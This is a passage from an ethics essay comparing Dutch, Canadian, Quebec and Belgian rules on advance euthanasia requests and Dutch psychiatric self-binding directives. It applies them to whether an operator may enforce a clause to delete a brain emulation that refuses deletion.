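Den Hartogh also accepts that he cannot demand euthanasia, but for a different reason. In his account, doctors feel a duty not to kill, which is not a duty to the patient, and severe suffering in front of them may be the only thing strong enough to overcome it. He understands why a doctor would not want to approach him with a needle while he dozes in the sunshine, but he resents the suggestion that the doctor is holding back for his sake.

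Both explanations show that a doctor may refuse to kill Margo, but neither shows that a willing doctor may do so. The reasoning applies to a deletion clause only if deletion is more like killing than like ending a treatment.

According to Wijsbek and Nys, the 2016 case was easier than Margo's because nobody had to decide whether the woman's critical or experiential interests should prevail. Ending her life served the critical interests she had expressed in her directive and, since the people around her agreed that she was suffering unbearably, her experiential interests as well.

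For the same reason, Hughes thinks the acquittal does not strengthen the case for putting earlier wishes above present interests. Asscher and van de Vathorst wanted to go further and remove the requirement of present suffering from Dutch law. On Hughes's reading, they would allow euthanasia even for Margo, because a person who writes a directive would have, or should have, considered that she might become happily demented. Hughes points out that even if she should have considered this, that is not evidence that she did.

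In 2016, however, the woman's words did not always agree with her directive, even though her interests did. A theory that ranks interests cannot be applied to a spoken "no" until it is clear whether the speaker is expressing an interest, making a decision or doing neither.

### If Margo said no

Margo has forgotten her directive, so her happiness is not an objection to it. It would be different if someone told her what was about to happen and she begged to live.

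Dworkin would say that her autonomy requires others to refuse. He argues from the case of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. Dworkin thinks that if the man pleads for blood while in his right mind, doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow, because he is making a new decision. But if an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled on recovering to find that he had received blood, giving it to him would violate his autonomy. He wants the transfusion equally in both cases, but he has the capacity to change his mind only in the first.

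Dworkin then applies the same reasoning to permanent dementia. The deranged Witness will recover and can complain about what the doctors did, whereas Margo never will. Dworkin thinks this makes no difference, because the expected complaint only confirms that the Witness had not changed his mind before he became deranged. Many readers will disagree, and he admits that his conclusion is austere. He accepts that people may find it inhumane to refuse a plea for life, or have other good reasons to grant it, but insists that granting it would go against the patient's autonomy. His argument requires that the patient has lost the general capacity to direct her life and did not change her mind before losing it.

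Wijsbek and Nys would ask, as they did for the woman in The Hague, whether the patient understands what euthanasia is. But they sympathise with people repelled by the killing of a conscious woman who does not know what is about to happen to her, and admit that their own judgement and intuition conflict.

Dresser asks whether Margo can still enjoy and take part in her life. An objection could be evidence that she can, but a patient who silently enjoys her lunch has a similar claim to protection. Jaworska would ask whether the plea expresses a value the patient still holds. "I want to see my daughter tomorrow" may express one, even if the patient has the wrong day and cannot remember her daughter's name. A cry of fright at a stranger with a needle need not express any value. Walsh would give weight to the plea as a preference that arose from the illness, and her argument is strongest if the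 earlier Margo could not have known what her later life would be like.

Unlike Dworkin, Den Hartogh thinks that a person's will still counts after she loses capacity, just as we do not simply disregard what young children want. He asks whether the patient knows what she is refusing. Until about the age of five, he reports, children think of death as a sleep from which one can wake, and a patient with dementia may say that she does not want to die without understanding death any better. In that case, her words do not conflict with the directive. If she understands to a significant extent what she is refusing, they do conflict with it, and he has no general solution for directives that refuse treatment. For euthanasia, however, he finds it unthinkable to end the life of a patient who knowingly resists, even if she is completely mistaken about her situation and prospects.

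## How other laws treat a refusal that contradicts an earlier instruction

Under Canadian law, if a patient without capacity refuses or resists the lethal drug, the doctor can no longer rely on her earlier consent, whether or not she knows what she is resisting. Den Hartogh would protect her only if she knows. The conflict does not arise in Belgium, because only patients who can confirm their request or who are irreversibly unconscious may receive euthanasia. Dutch law on psychiatric treatment, by contrast, lets a person arrange in advance for others to override her refusal.

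### Canada's waiver of final consent

Canadian law groups euthanasia and assisted suicide together as medical assistance in dying. Even a patient who has made a written request must normally consent again immediately before she receives it. Section 241.2 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), in the version current to October 2024, also requires the doctor or nurse practitioner to offer her a last opportunity to withdraw. The need for final consent gave someone who expected to lose capacity before her chosen date a reason to die sooner than she wanted. The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code (medical assistance in dying)* (2021), which received assent on 17 March 2021, added an exception, the waiver of final consent.

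The waiver is open only to patients whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. It works as follows:

1. While she still has capacity, the patient meets all the criteria for an assisted death, including intolerable suffering and an advanced, irreversible decline.
2. She and the practitioner agree in writing on the day when the practitioner will give her the drug.
3. The practitioner warns her that she may lose capacity before that day.
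4. She consents in writing to receiving the drug on or before that day if this happens.
5. If she does lose capacity, the practitioner may give her the drug as agreed, unless she shows refusal or resistance "by words, sounds or gestures".

CAMAP's *Guidance on the Use of a Waiver of Final Consent* (2024), written for Canadian practitioners, explains that the waiver is not itself a request for an assisted death. It covers the interval between qualifying for one and receiving it, whereas a Dutch directive may describe a condition that is years away. The fixed-term clause also names a date, as the waiver does. But a Canadian who still has capacity on the agreed date must consent again, so the waiver does not support overriding a lucid person's refusal.

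Once a patient without capacity shows refusal or resistance, the practitioner may no longer act on her written consent. The Code makes no exception for patients who do not understand what they are refusing. A patient also cannot waive this protection in the written arrangement, so adding "whatever I then say" would have no effect. A single refusal will usually end the plan permanently, because she cannot give new consent without capacity.

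Under the Code, resistance does not include "involuntary words, sounds or gestures made in response to contact", such as a hand jerking when a needle touches it.

A separate provision covers patients who take the lethal drug themselves. They can arrange for the practitioner to give a second drug if they lose capacity but do not die within an agreed time. This provision has no condition about refusal or resistance. This may be because the patient has just acted on her own decision, so nobody has to rely on an old document to know what she wanted.

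### The movement in the 2016 case

The woman in The Hague could not have used a Canadian waiver, because she had never agreed on a date with a doctor. But the Canadian test for resistance can be applied to what happened when she died. Her movement at the drip and her attempt to sit up during the injection would fall within the exclusion only if someone showed that they were both involuntary and responses to contact.

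A Canadian court would probably find her movements involuntary if it accepted, as the District Court did, that they were reflexes. But Arends described to the review committee the patient's frightened attempt to draw back her hands. That movement would be voluntary, so it could count as resistance to the drug's administration without being a decision about euthanasia.

The movement at the drip was plausibly a response to contact. The attempt to sit up is harder to classify, because she may have been reacting to the drug in her bloodstream, and section 241.2 does not define contact. Arends's lawyer could reply that the exclusion's opening words, "for greater certainty", suggest it only clarifies the main rule. On that reading, no involuntary movement demonstrates refusal or resistance, whatever caused it.

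The order of events also matters, because if the woman was resisting when she pulled back from the drip, Arends would have lost her authority to continue before she injected any thiopental. A court could avoid that result by distinguishing resistance to the drip from resistance to the lethal drug, though the drip's only purpose was to deliver the drug.

The woman's remark to her GP three months earlier, that euthanasia went too far, might be a greater obstacle. The Canadian provision does not require her to understand euthanasia, and it sets no time limit on a refusal. A court might therefore hold that her remark had ended the authorisation in January. Or it might hold that she was reacting to a general idea, not refusing a drug that anyone was about to give her.

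Section 241.2, the Canadian provision, does not mention sedation, so it is unclear how it would apply to the sedative in her coffee. A patient who has unknowingly drunk a sedative may be too drowsy to resist, and on a literal reading the practitioner could then proceed. Because the rule depends on visible resistance, it gives practitioners a reason to suppress that resistance.

### Quebec's advance requests

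Since October 2024, people in Quebec have been able to request an assisted death long before they qualify for one. The amending statute, *An Act to amend the Act respecting end-of-life care* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2023), received assent in June 2023. The federal Criminal Code has no equivalent (Parliament of Canada, Senate Bill S-231, preamble).

The *Act respecting end-of-life care* (Québec Official Publisher, 2014) sets the conditions for an advance request. The person must be an adult with capacity and must already have a serious and incurable illness that leads to incapacity, so a healthy person who fears dementia cannot make one. A doctor or specialised nurse practitioner helps her describe in detail the signs of illness that will later count as her consent. These signs must be medically recognised and observable. She signs the request before a notary or two witnesses, and the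 professional or notary enters it in a register. She may name a trusted person to alert staff when the signs appear.

When the time comes, two professionals must agree that she has lost capacity, that the signs she described keep recurring, and that her decline is advanced and irreversible. They must also have reason to believe that she is suffering unbearably and that nothing she would find tolerable can relieve it. These conditions are close to the Dutch ones, but the directive in the 2016 case would probably have failed them because it relied on a move to a nursing home, which is not a sign of illness.

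The Act is stricter about refusal than the Dutch ruling. Professionals must respect any refusal the patient expresses, and "it is prohibited to disregard it in any manner". If they do not proceed because she has refused, her request lapses and they must have it removed from the register. If they do not proceed for another reason, such as doubt that she is suffering unbearably, the request remains valid.

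While she still has capacity, however, she can withdraw the request only by completing an official form with a professional who certifies that capacity. After she loses capacity, any refusal of the assisted death is enough. A form makes sense for changing an entry in a register that staff may not consult for years, but it would be unreasonable to demand one from a confused patient who is about to receive a lethal drug.

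Patients with dementia often resist washing, dressing or medication. If a patient in Quebec shows such behaviour, the professional must "rule out the possibility" that she is refusing the assisted death, and must record both the behaviour and the conclusion. In the 2016 case, doubt about what the woman's movement meant worked in Arends's favour before the disciplinary boards. In Quebec, the same doubt would prevent the professional from going ahead. Arends had not considered that the woman might be refusing, so she would have failed this duty even if the movement at the drip was a reflex. The duty is less clear once the injection has begun, because the Act requires the assessment before the professional gives the drug.

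Professionals in Quebec must also notify a provincial commission within 30 days of learning that a patient has refused. These reports could eventually show how often patients refuse something they requested in advance. The Dutch committees have no comparable figures.

### Belgium's limit to unconscious patients

*Euthanasia in Dementia* (Marijnissen, Chambaere and Oude Voshaar, 2022) compares the Act that legalised euthanasia in Belgium in 2002 with the Dutch one. A Belgian patient must have capacity when she makes her request, repeat it, and confirm it immediately before the doctor ends her life. An advance declaration can replace that confirmation only if she is in an irreversible coma or vegetative state. She must have made the declaration before two witnesses, at least one of whom would gain nothing materially from her death.

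A Belgian doctor never has to decide whether the protests of a patient with advanced dementia count against her earlier request for euthanasia. The doctor may not end the patient's life while she is awake and lacks capacity, even if she asks for it, and a patient who is irreversibly unconscious cannot object.

Dutch law allows euthanasia based on a written declaration only when the patient is still suffering. According to Marijnissen and colleagues, it excludes irreversibly unconscious patients because nobody can establish that they are suffering unbearably. Belgian law, by contrast, allows it when the patient no longer has experiences that could conflict with the declaration.

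The Belgian rule disadvantages people who would want euthanasia in advanced dementia, because they have to ask while they still have capacity. The novelist Hugo Claus did so and received euthanasia in 2008, in the early stages of dementia. Marijnissen and colleagues reported in 2022 that proposals to extend the Act to advanced dementia had so far failed.

A similar rule for emulations would let operators enforce a deletion clause only if the emulation had permanently stopped responding. Operators could not use either the fixed-term clause or the defect clause to delete an emulation that could say no.

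### Self-binding directives in Dutch psychiatry

A person with bipolar disorder may know that during a manic episode she will spend her savings and refuse medication because she feels perfectly well. In a self-binding directive, she consents in advance to compulsory treatment and instructs clinicians to overrule that refusal. Ulysses makes a similar arrangement in Homer's *Odyssey* when he wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release.

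The Netherlands has had legal provisions for these directives since 2008, which makes it one of very few places with such a law, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023). The current rules are in the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, in force since January 2020. According to the text from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service, the person must be at least sixteen and able to make a reasonable appraisal of her interests in her psychiatric care. An independent doctor or another designated expert must assess this. She and the clinician responsible for her care then write down:

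- when she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm;
- what care she may receive, and for how long at most;
- when the compulsory care must end;
- how long the directive remains valid;
- which relatives or friends staff should contact.

She can change or withdraw the directive, but the same formalities apply, including the assessment of her capacity, so she cannot cancel it simply by saying no during the crisis. A German study, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, treats this as a defining feature of such directives.

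Even with a signed directive, clinicians generally need a judge's authorisation to treat a patient against her will. A psychiatrist who has not treated her in the past year must report on her present condition, and the judge must have a lawyer assigned to her if she does not have one. Compulsory care must be a last resort, proportionate and likely to work. The judge examines the case before treatment, whereas the euthanasia review committees examine a case only after the patient has died.

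These safeguards can defeat the purpose of the directive. A comparison of three European countries, also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that authorisation can take more than four weeks, by which time a manic patient may already have done the damage she wanted to prevent. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* concludes that rules meant to enhance patients' autonomy also create more bureaucracy for them.

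A patient's resistance counts under the Act even if she lacks capacity. Under the consolidated text in internetconsultatie.nl's *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), a patient aged sixteen or over is resisting if she or her representative resists. Resistance from a patient without capacity ends the authorisation for an assisted death in Canada, while in Dutch psychiatry it means that clinicians need legal authority to continue.

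The permitted measures include medication, seclusion and admission to hospital, but not ending the patient's life. One stated aim of compulsory care is to restore the patient's mental health so that she regains as much autonomy as possible. The criteria also exclude dementia, which a separate law covers. The Dutch legislature thus let people bind themselves against a later refusal where treatment may restore their ability to decide.

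*Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* notes that clinicians may treat a patient who poses a risk of serious harm to herself or others, even against preferences she recorded in advance. The risk of harm can therefore justify treatment that she refused earlier and still refuses. A deletion clause that does not mention harm has only the earlier instruction to justify it.

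### What patients report

People rarely make self-binding directives, and clinicians rarely provide compulsory care based on one, so there is little evidence about how they work. Between February 2020 and October 2021, van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients with a directive, thirteen professionals and one policy expert.

Most of the patients and professionals considered greater autonomy the main benefit. One patient expected to have no say during a crisis, but could at least use the directive to rule out an institution where they knew too many people. Another never became dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory admission and valued being able to get help earlier. A psychologist described a patient who used her directive to ask for medication as soon as possible, because waiting for it could double the length of her stay. According to the policy expert, just having a directive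 made some patients feel calm enough to continue treatment voluntarily.

Participants also reported that staff could not always find the directive in a crisis, struggled to decide when to activate it, and sometimes could not carry out its instructions. Some patients were disappointed that professionals had not followed their directives, whereas critics of self-binding expect patients to feel betrayed by their earlier selves.

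There is more evidence on what people think of self-binding directives. Van Melle and colleagues cite a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder in which 69% wanted a self-binding clause in their own advance directive. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed respondents' reasons in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. Of the 565 people who answered in their own words, 82% supported self-binding directives and 12% rejected them. Supporters mostly cited their distorted thinking during a crisis, while opponents and undecided respondents mostly had practical concerns.

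The survey went to a British charity's mailing list, and such directives were not legally enforceable in Britain, so respondents were judging a hypothetical arrangement. The Dutch patients had real directives, but they could take part without having received compulsory treatment under one. The researchers found them through their clinicians, and three of the seven patients worked for mental health institutions. Someone who felt betrayed by a directive and left psychiatric care would probably not have been in the sample. The studies show substantial support for planning an override, but they are weaker evidence that patients approve after clinicians have overruled them.

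### Recovery and later approval

Even without such evidence, recovery makes overriding a refusal easier to justify. The treatment has a maximum duration, and a patient who regains capacity can say that clinicians misunderstood her or that the treatment was worse than the episode. She can then rewrite or withdraw the directive before she becomes ill again.

Someone with bipolar disorder may also know what she is planning for, since she may have had several episodes before she signs. That weakens Paul's objection about experiences nobody can imagine beforehand. After each later episode, she can compare her instructions with what happened.

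Later approval is still imperfect evidence. Treatment may change a patient's opinion of it, and she may be glad to have recovered but angry about how staff restrained her. Dworkin holds that her instruction would have the same authority even if she never recovered. Even if he is right, clinicians can be wrong about what she wanted or whether she is in the state she described, and she can correct them only if she lives and recovers.

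### The cost of misreading a refusal

Staff who interpret a patient's words and movements can mistakenly either override a refusal that she meant or give up the plan because of a word or movement that had nothing to do with it.

| Earlier instruction | Staff override a real refusal | Staff mistake something else for a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian waiver or Quebec advance request | She dies against her will | She lives on in a state she wanted to avoid, and usually cannot renew her consent |
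| Dutch euthanasia directive | She dies against her will | She may go on suffering, but the directive can still apply later |
| Dutch self-binding directive | She receives unwanted treatment for a limited time | Her crisis continues and may cause serious harm |

Death is irreversible, which helps to explain why an earlier instruction can override a refusal in Dutch psychiatry but not in a Canadian assisted death. That doesn't explain why Canadian and Dutch law differ on euthanasia, which is irreversible in both countries. Canadian and Quebec law create a greater risk that a patient who still wants to die will be denied euthanasia, because one misunderstood gesture can prevent it. The Dutch ruling creates a greater risk that a patient will be given euthanasia after she has stopped wanting it, because she may be unable to express this in a way that her doctor recognises as a refusal.

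The best argument for the Dutch approach to euthanasia is that the woman in The Hague would never have regained the ability to make her own decision, so waiting would only have prolonged her suffering. This argument is much weaker if the one who objects might regain that ability, as a psychiatric patient may within weeks, or if others can stop the suffering without ending a life, as an operator might by pausing an emulation.

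## A competent emulation that objects

Suppose a woman signs the fixed-term clause and dies when a laboratory scans her brain. Her emulation runs for a year and finishes most of the work she left. On the deletion date, it explains the clause correctly to its operator, remembers the afternoon she signed it, and can repeat her reasons. It then refuses to be deleted, saying that the year has gone better than she expected and that it no longer shares her dread of existing forever.

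This emulation has decision-making capacity. By 2016 the woman in The Hague had lost hers, and Margo had forgotten her directive altogether.

### Where the Dutch rule stops

Under the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling, a doctor may rely on a written request only once the patient can no longer form and express a will about ending her life. The emulation has expressed such a will, so its refusal counts as withdrawing the request.

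The clause's closing words, "whatever it then says", do not help the operator. The Court left open whether a patient may tell her doctor to ignore protests she makes after losing capacity, but even if she may, her directive has no effect while she can still decide for herself.

An operator could not get round this by pausing the emulation shortly before the deletion date so that it cannot express anything. A doctor could not invoke a directive because the patient was asleep, since he could wait for her to wake, and the operator can likewise restart the emulation at any time. If the emulation refused before it was paused, the refusal still stands, because a withdrawal remains valid after the capacity to make it is lost.

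The clause would not meet the Dutch conditions even if the emulation said nothing, because the emulation is not suffering and the operator is not a doctor.

Philosophers who would enforce Margo's directive have no reason to enforce this clause. Dworkin would give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who asks for it in his right mind, even if he had earlier signed a refusal. In den Hartogh's terms, the emulation has revoked its earlier values, not merely lost them.

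The operator may suspect that the emulation only sounds competent. An independent assessor could test its competence as a doctor would test a patient's. If the assessor remains unsure, the operator should wait, because a mistaken deletion is irreversible unless there is another copy.

### The case for enforcing the clause anyway

A defender of the clause can accept all this and reply that euthanasia law is the wrong model. Nobody brings a patient into existence on the terms of a contract, whereas this emulation exists because of one. The argument from conditional creation runs as follows:

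1. The original would not have let anyone scan her brain without the clause.
2. Without the scan, the emulation would not exist.
3. Its year of life was worth having, as it says itself.
4. The clause has therefore done the emulation no harm overall, and it has no complaint if the operator enforces it.

The first step depends on who insisted on the clause. If the woman did, enforcing it at least respects a condition that mattered to her. If the company refuses to scan anyone who will not sign, it is relying on a condition it imposed itself.

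The conclusion does not follow in either case, because the argument compares a year of life with no life at all, while on the deletion date the operator chooses between deleting the emulation and letting it continue. Suppose a couple have a second child only because they want one of her kidneys for her brother. At eighteen she is glad to be alive and refuses the operation. She would not exist without her parents' plan, but that gives no surgeon permission to operate. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a set of tentative principles from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose that creators should treat digital minds so that they are likely to approve of having been created. The emulation may well approve of having been created and still object to its deletion.

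The argument is more plausible as advice to lawmakers. If courts refuse to enforce deletion clauses, cautious people may refuse to be scanned, and some emulations that would have had a good year will never exist. That is a loss if it is good to create happy minds. But a legislature that accepted this reasoning would permit the deletion of existing minds, over their protests, to encourage the creation of others. It could encourage scanning in less drastic ways, for example by guaranteeing that no one may copy an emulation without its permission.

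A second argument for deletion is that the emulation remembers agreeing to it. The emulation has used the hardware for a year, knowing the terms, and now refuses to keep them. This may be unfair to the operator, as it would be unfair for an employee to accept a generous salary for a fixed term and then refuse to leave. The emulation may therefore owe the operator something, but the remedy need not be deletion. A singer who breaks her promise to perform may have to pay the theatre, but a court would not normally force her to sing. The emulation could give up its job or pay for its own hardware. It also had no chance to decline the year, because it was already running when it could first consider the terms.

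A third argument is based on the original's own interests. She may not want anyone to keep copying her mind long after her death. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of brain emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds, because a thief could torture or enslave a copy or extract its secrets. A person could reasonably want protection from this even if she will never know what happens.

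The operator can provide most of that protection without deleting a running emulation. He can destroy the stored scan, which has no experiences, and agree to make no more copies. If the original feared being trapped in an endless existence, he can let the emulation end itself whenever it wants, a right that emulations usually have in Hanson's scenario. The only wish these measures cannot satisfy is that no mind like hers should exist after the year is over, even one that is glad to exist. That wish has to be weighed against the emulation's interest in living.

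### Copies that end after a task

Hanson's scenario supports the clause in a different way, because most emulations in it are temporary copies that someone deletes after a short task. He assumes that emulations become cheap and uses standard economics and other sciences to work out how they would live. An emulation makes a copy of itself, which he calls a spur, at the start of a working day, and by the end of the day the spur has ended or retired. Many spur tasks take about an hour of the copy's own time. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the emulation that continues does not learn from the work.

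Hanson expects emulations to regard such an ending as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. In *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book*, Michael Cerullo suggested that emulations might care about identity as much as people do now. Hanson answered with the example of someone who takes a drug at the start of a party, knowing she will not remember the evening. As the party ends, she probably does not think she is about to die. She expects to continue the next day with a gap in her memory.

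As further reasons, he told Cerullo that people are culturally flexible enough to see endings and identity in many ways, and that a competitive economy will favour the attitudes that make workers productive. He also thinks there is no "reality" of personal identity, because people can choose, within wide limits, what to see as "me". In his talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he similarly says that emulations adopt the more relaxed attitude "because it helps them get along".

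The party comparison does not fit the fixed-term clause. The guest wakes up the next morning, and the emulation that made a spur goes on after the spur ends. But the woman who signed the fixed-term clause is dead, so nobody will survive the deletion with only a gap in her memory.

Even where someone does continue, the comparison supports a right to change one's mind. If the guest fell in love at the party and asked for an antidote so that she could remember the evening, her earlier wish to forget it would not give her friends a good reason to refuse. Hanson's other reasons don't support the operator either. An attitude can be useful to an employer without being correct, and if people may choose what to see as "me", the emulation may too.

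In Hanson's account, the main decision comes before the copying. An emulation can typically approve or veto a new copy after asking about its job, location and friends. It should be willing to take any of the resulting roles, because it may find itself in any of them after the split. This is better consent than signing a clause about a kind of life one has never tried, because an emulation that makes spurs every day knows roughly what a spur's day is like.

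A copy may nevertheless change its mind. In one of Hanson's examples, an emulation lets others store a copy and wake it later with the offer of a new life. If the copy declines, Hanson expects the emulation's earlier agreement to determine whether others retire it or end it. But he is forecasting what such a society would do, not arguing that the copy has no right to object. His example also concerns a copy that refuses a job, which is different from refusing to be deleted.

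If the operator's concern is money, he could retire the emulation to a very slow speed instead of deleting it. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. The money that would run it for a year at human speed would therefore run it for about a thousand years at a thousandth of that speed, and it would experience one more year of life. The emulation might prefer this to deletion, even though its life would be strange and isolated and its safety would depend on institutions lasting for centuries.

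### Minds chosen because they agree

In a review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Hanson's forecast depends on whose brains get copied. Hanson often reasons that emulations will do what humans typically do, because they are copies of humans, but he also says that nearly all of them will come from a small group of carefully selected people. Caplan asks why employers would not select the most "robot-like" humans, who work all the time and serve without complaining, and why they would not threaten emulations with pain or sudden death. Unlike a free worker, an emulation that belongs to someone cannot quit if its employer hurts it.

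Caplan later argued that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves. He expects that most people will not see emulations as human, so the law will not protect them. Humans will decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. An employer can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death pressure to find out how well they can work, then punish any other copy that does worse. An owner who has selected docile minds has little reason to fear a rebellion. This does not trouble Caplan, because he thinks emulations would not be conscious. If he is right, a deletion clause is only an instruction about property.

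Hanson replies in several posts on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In *The Future of Slavery*, he describes control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, and calls someone a slave when another person owns all of them. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he reported that after reading the research on slavery he could find no rationale for the claim that all emulations would be fully slaves, although Caplan says this overstates what he claimed. In the book, Hanson accepts that slavery is possible but gives an economic reason to expect little of it. If competition pushes wages down to about the cost of running a worker, an owner gains little by not paying her.

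Hanson also wrote, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, that the docility of emulations matters little to most of his book. But it matters a great deal to anyone who uses his spurs as evidence about deletion, because on his account competition selects minds that are comfortable with ending. Their calm would therefore be better evidence of that selection than of what they lose, and it would not prove that they don't mind being deleted.

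Caplan's point about threats also applies to the fixed-term clause. If the operator may choose whether to enforce it, he can offer the emulation another year in return for longer hours or silence about how he treats it. The woman who signed the clause to avoid an endless existence would have given him a way to control her successor. He would lose this power if he had to enforce the clause, but then the deletion would be certain. He would also lose it if the emulation could revoke the clause.

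Bostrom and Shulman propose that an AI capable of giving informed consent should not be used for work without it. But they add that such consent is "not reliably sufficient" to protect even a digital mind as capable as an adult human. They are particularly concerned about minds engineered to consent, and about an unusually compliant individual who meets market demand by making so many copies of itself that they become an exploited underclass, even if each copy agrees sincerely.

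This should make a court cautious about an emulation that accepts its deletion. The emulation in this case refuses, so the paper's first principle is more relevant. The paper applies that principle to work, but it would be odd to require an emulation's consent for work and not for deletion.

An operator could also engineer an emulation's consent. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that creates an emulation called Emma by combining the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company erases Emma's memory when she makes choices it dislikes, and adjusts her until she deeply holds the values it wants and they feel authentic to her. It also gives her an aversion to reflecting on those values. Emma could pass an ordinary interview about consent even though her answers would come from the company's adjustments.

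A simpler method, which requires no such adjustment, is to ask an earlier copy. In Hanson's scenario, emulations can save a copy of themselves every few minutes, so an operator facing a refusal could load one from the first week, before the emulation changed its mind, and ask it to confirm the clause. It might readily do so, but it would lack the eleven or so months of experience that led to the refusal, and the operator could keep trying earlier copies until one gave the answer he wanted. A saved copy can help establish what the woman meant by the clause, but it cannot consent for the later emulation.

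### The same person or someone else

The signature on the clause does not authorise the operator to delete the emulation. If the emulation is the person who signed, it is free to revoke the clause, and if it is someone else, it never agreed to the clause.

Bostrom and Shulman take the first view of identity and hold that a human being can survive as an emulation, much as a patient survives a coma and becomes conscious again. Suppose a woman expecting to fall into a coma had signed a directive asking the hospital to kill her a year after she woke. If she woke with a clear mind and told the staff to tear it up, they would have to treat it as cancelled.

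One reply is that people can make commitments they cannot later revoke. A woman who gives her house to her daughter, for example, cannot take it back if she later regrets it. If people could cancel every commitment at will, others could not rely on them, and they would lose a valuable way of controlling their future. The woman who signed the fixed-term clause may have foreseen that her emulation would want another year, then another, and never find the right time to stop. She wrote "whatever it then says" because she expected it to refuse.

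That explains why she wanted the clause to be binding, but not why it should be. Someone who gives away a house is still free to live as she likes, and the daughter can plan around owning it. But the fixed-term clause gives an operator power over someone's life, and Dutch law does not let people transfer that power by agreement to anyone who is not a doctor. Even a Dutch self-binding directive overrules a refusal only for a limited time, and its author can withdraw it while she has capacity.

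Wanting another year is also not a sign of incapacity. Most healthy people would want one if asked every year, and nobody concludes that they have lost their judgement. If a wish to live showed that the emulation was giving in to temptation, the emulation could never validly refuse deletion.

On the second view, the emulation is a new person, and a defender of the clause can say that its creator was entitled to set the terms of its existence. Creators have some authority of this kind. A parent can decide where a child lives and can attach conditions to the child's inheritance. The original could decide that the emulation may not inherit her savings, or that the operator will stop paying for its hardware after a year. Hanson's emulations have to pay their own running costs, and a creator does not obviously owe her successor free computing forever.

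But stopping the payments is different from deleting the emulation. If the operator saves its state, the emulation may find work, receive support from a charity, or resume at a slower speed. Deletion makes all of this impossible. A creator does not have the authority to delete a being whose life matters for its own sake. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence in different ways. They also point out that parents have reason not to harm their child both because of her own moral status and because of their special relationship to her. By that reasoning, creating someone adds to one's duties towards her.

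A more ambitious reply is to reject both halves of the dilemma and hold that a successor can inherit commitments without being the one who made them. A company that takes over another takes on its debts, whether or not it counts as the same company. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that, just as we hold people responsible for what they did years ago, closely related AI instances might share rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or reputation. Perhaps the original and the emulation share the clause in this way and can cancel it only together. The original's death would then make the clause permanent.

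This could work for a debt, since the emulation might have to honour the woman's contracts if it wants her royalties. However, a successor normally inherits powers as well as burdens. The company can renegotiate the debt, or default and face the ordinary consequences, and an emulation that inherited the clause would have similar grounds for claiming the power to change it. If changing the clause required the dead woman's permission, the emulation would have her obligations without her freedom to reconsider them. Shared responsibility for a reputation is also very different from a duty to die.

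How much the emulation still resembles the signer depends on its speed as well as the date. Hanson expects emulations typically to run at about a thousand times human speed. At that rate, the emulation would have lived for about a thousand years when the fixed-term clause fell due, and might reasonably regard the signer as a distant ancestor. At a thousandth of human speed, it would have experienced less than nine hours and would be almost exactly the woman who signed, except that it had changed its mind. Hanson leaves open whether identity fades gradually or breaks at some point as copies grow apart. The operator does not need to know which is right, because neither emulation has given him consent that still stands.

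He also cannot treat the emulation as the signer when he wants to hold it to the clause, and as a third party to the contract when it tries to withdraw.

### If the original is alive

Now suppose the laboratory can scan a brain without harming it. A year later the original is alive and well. She confirms that she meant the fixed-term clause and demands that the operator delete the emulation, which still objects.

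Her evidence settles what the clause means, which was the hardest question about the directive in the 2016 case. But her demand still falls outside Dutch euthanasia law, under which a patient may ask a doctor to end the patient's own life. If the original and the emulation are two people, she is asking for the death of someone else. If they are somehow one person, that person is both demanding the deletion and refusing it, and no doctor could call this a well-considered request.

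Keeping the body that signed does not strengthen the original's claim, though she may feel that it does, because it makes the emulation easier to see as someone else. Her demand also looks less reasonable with the roles reversed. Suppose both remember signing a clause under which the original must die after a year so that the emulation can take over her life. The emulation insists on it, but the original has changed her mind. Hardly anyone would let the emulation enforce the clause, although it remembers signing just as clearly as she does.

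Hanson's comparison with forgetting fits this case better than the first case, because the original will continue after the deletion. It may be a fair description of deleting a copy that has existed for an hour and is content to end. But this emulation has spent a year making its own friends and doing its own work. When it is deleted, it loses everything it has, including a year that the original never had and will not remember.

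She does have good reasons to want some control over the emulation. It knows her secrets and passwords, remembers her marriage as she does, and could persuade a bank that it is her. A court could order it to use another name, leave her accounts and family alone, and make no copies of itself. Bostrom and Shulman accept that there may sometimes be practical reasons for the law to treat two beings differently even if they have the same moral status. Their example is limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies.

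The original also has responsibilities. Bostrom and Shulman say that an AI's creators must consider its welfare, and they count whoever causes a particular instance of it to exist as a creator. The original agreed to the scan knowing that it would produce someone who thinks as she does and might want to live. If the emulation cannot yet support itself, she may owe it part of the cost of running it.

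## A damaged emulation that objects

Another woman signs the defect clause: "Delete the emulation if it is severely confused and cannot recognise my family, whatever it then says." She dies when a laboratory scans her brain, and the scan is flawed. Her emulation asks several times an hour where it is. It mistakes her daughter for a nurse and her husband for a stranger. It says no when the operator tells it that he is going to delete it, but when he asks what it thinks deletion means, it answers that it has already had lunch.

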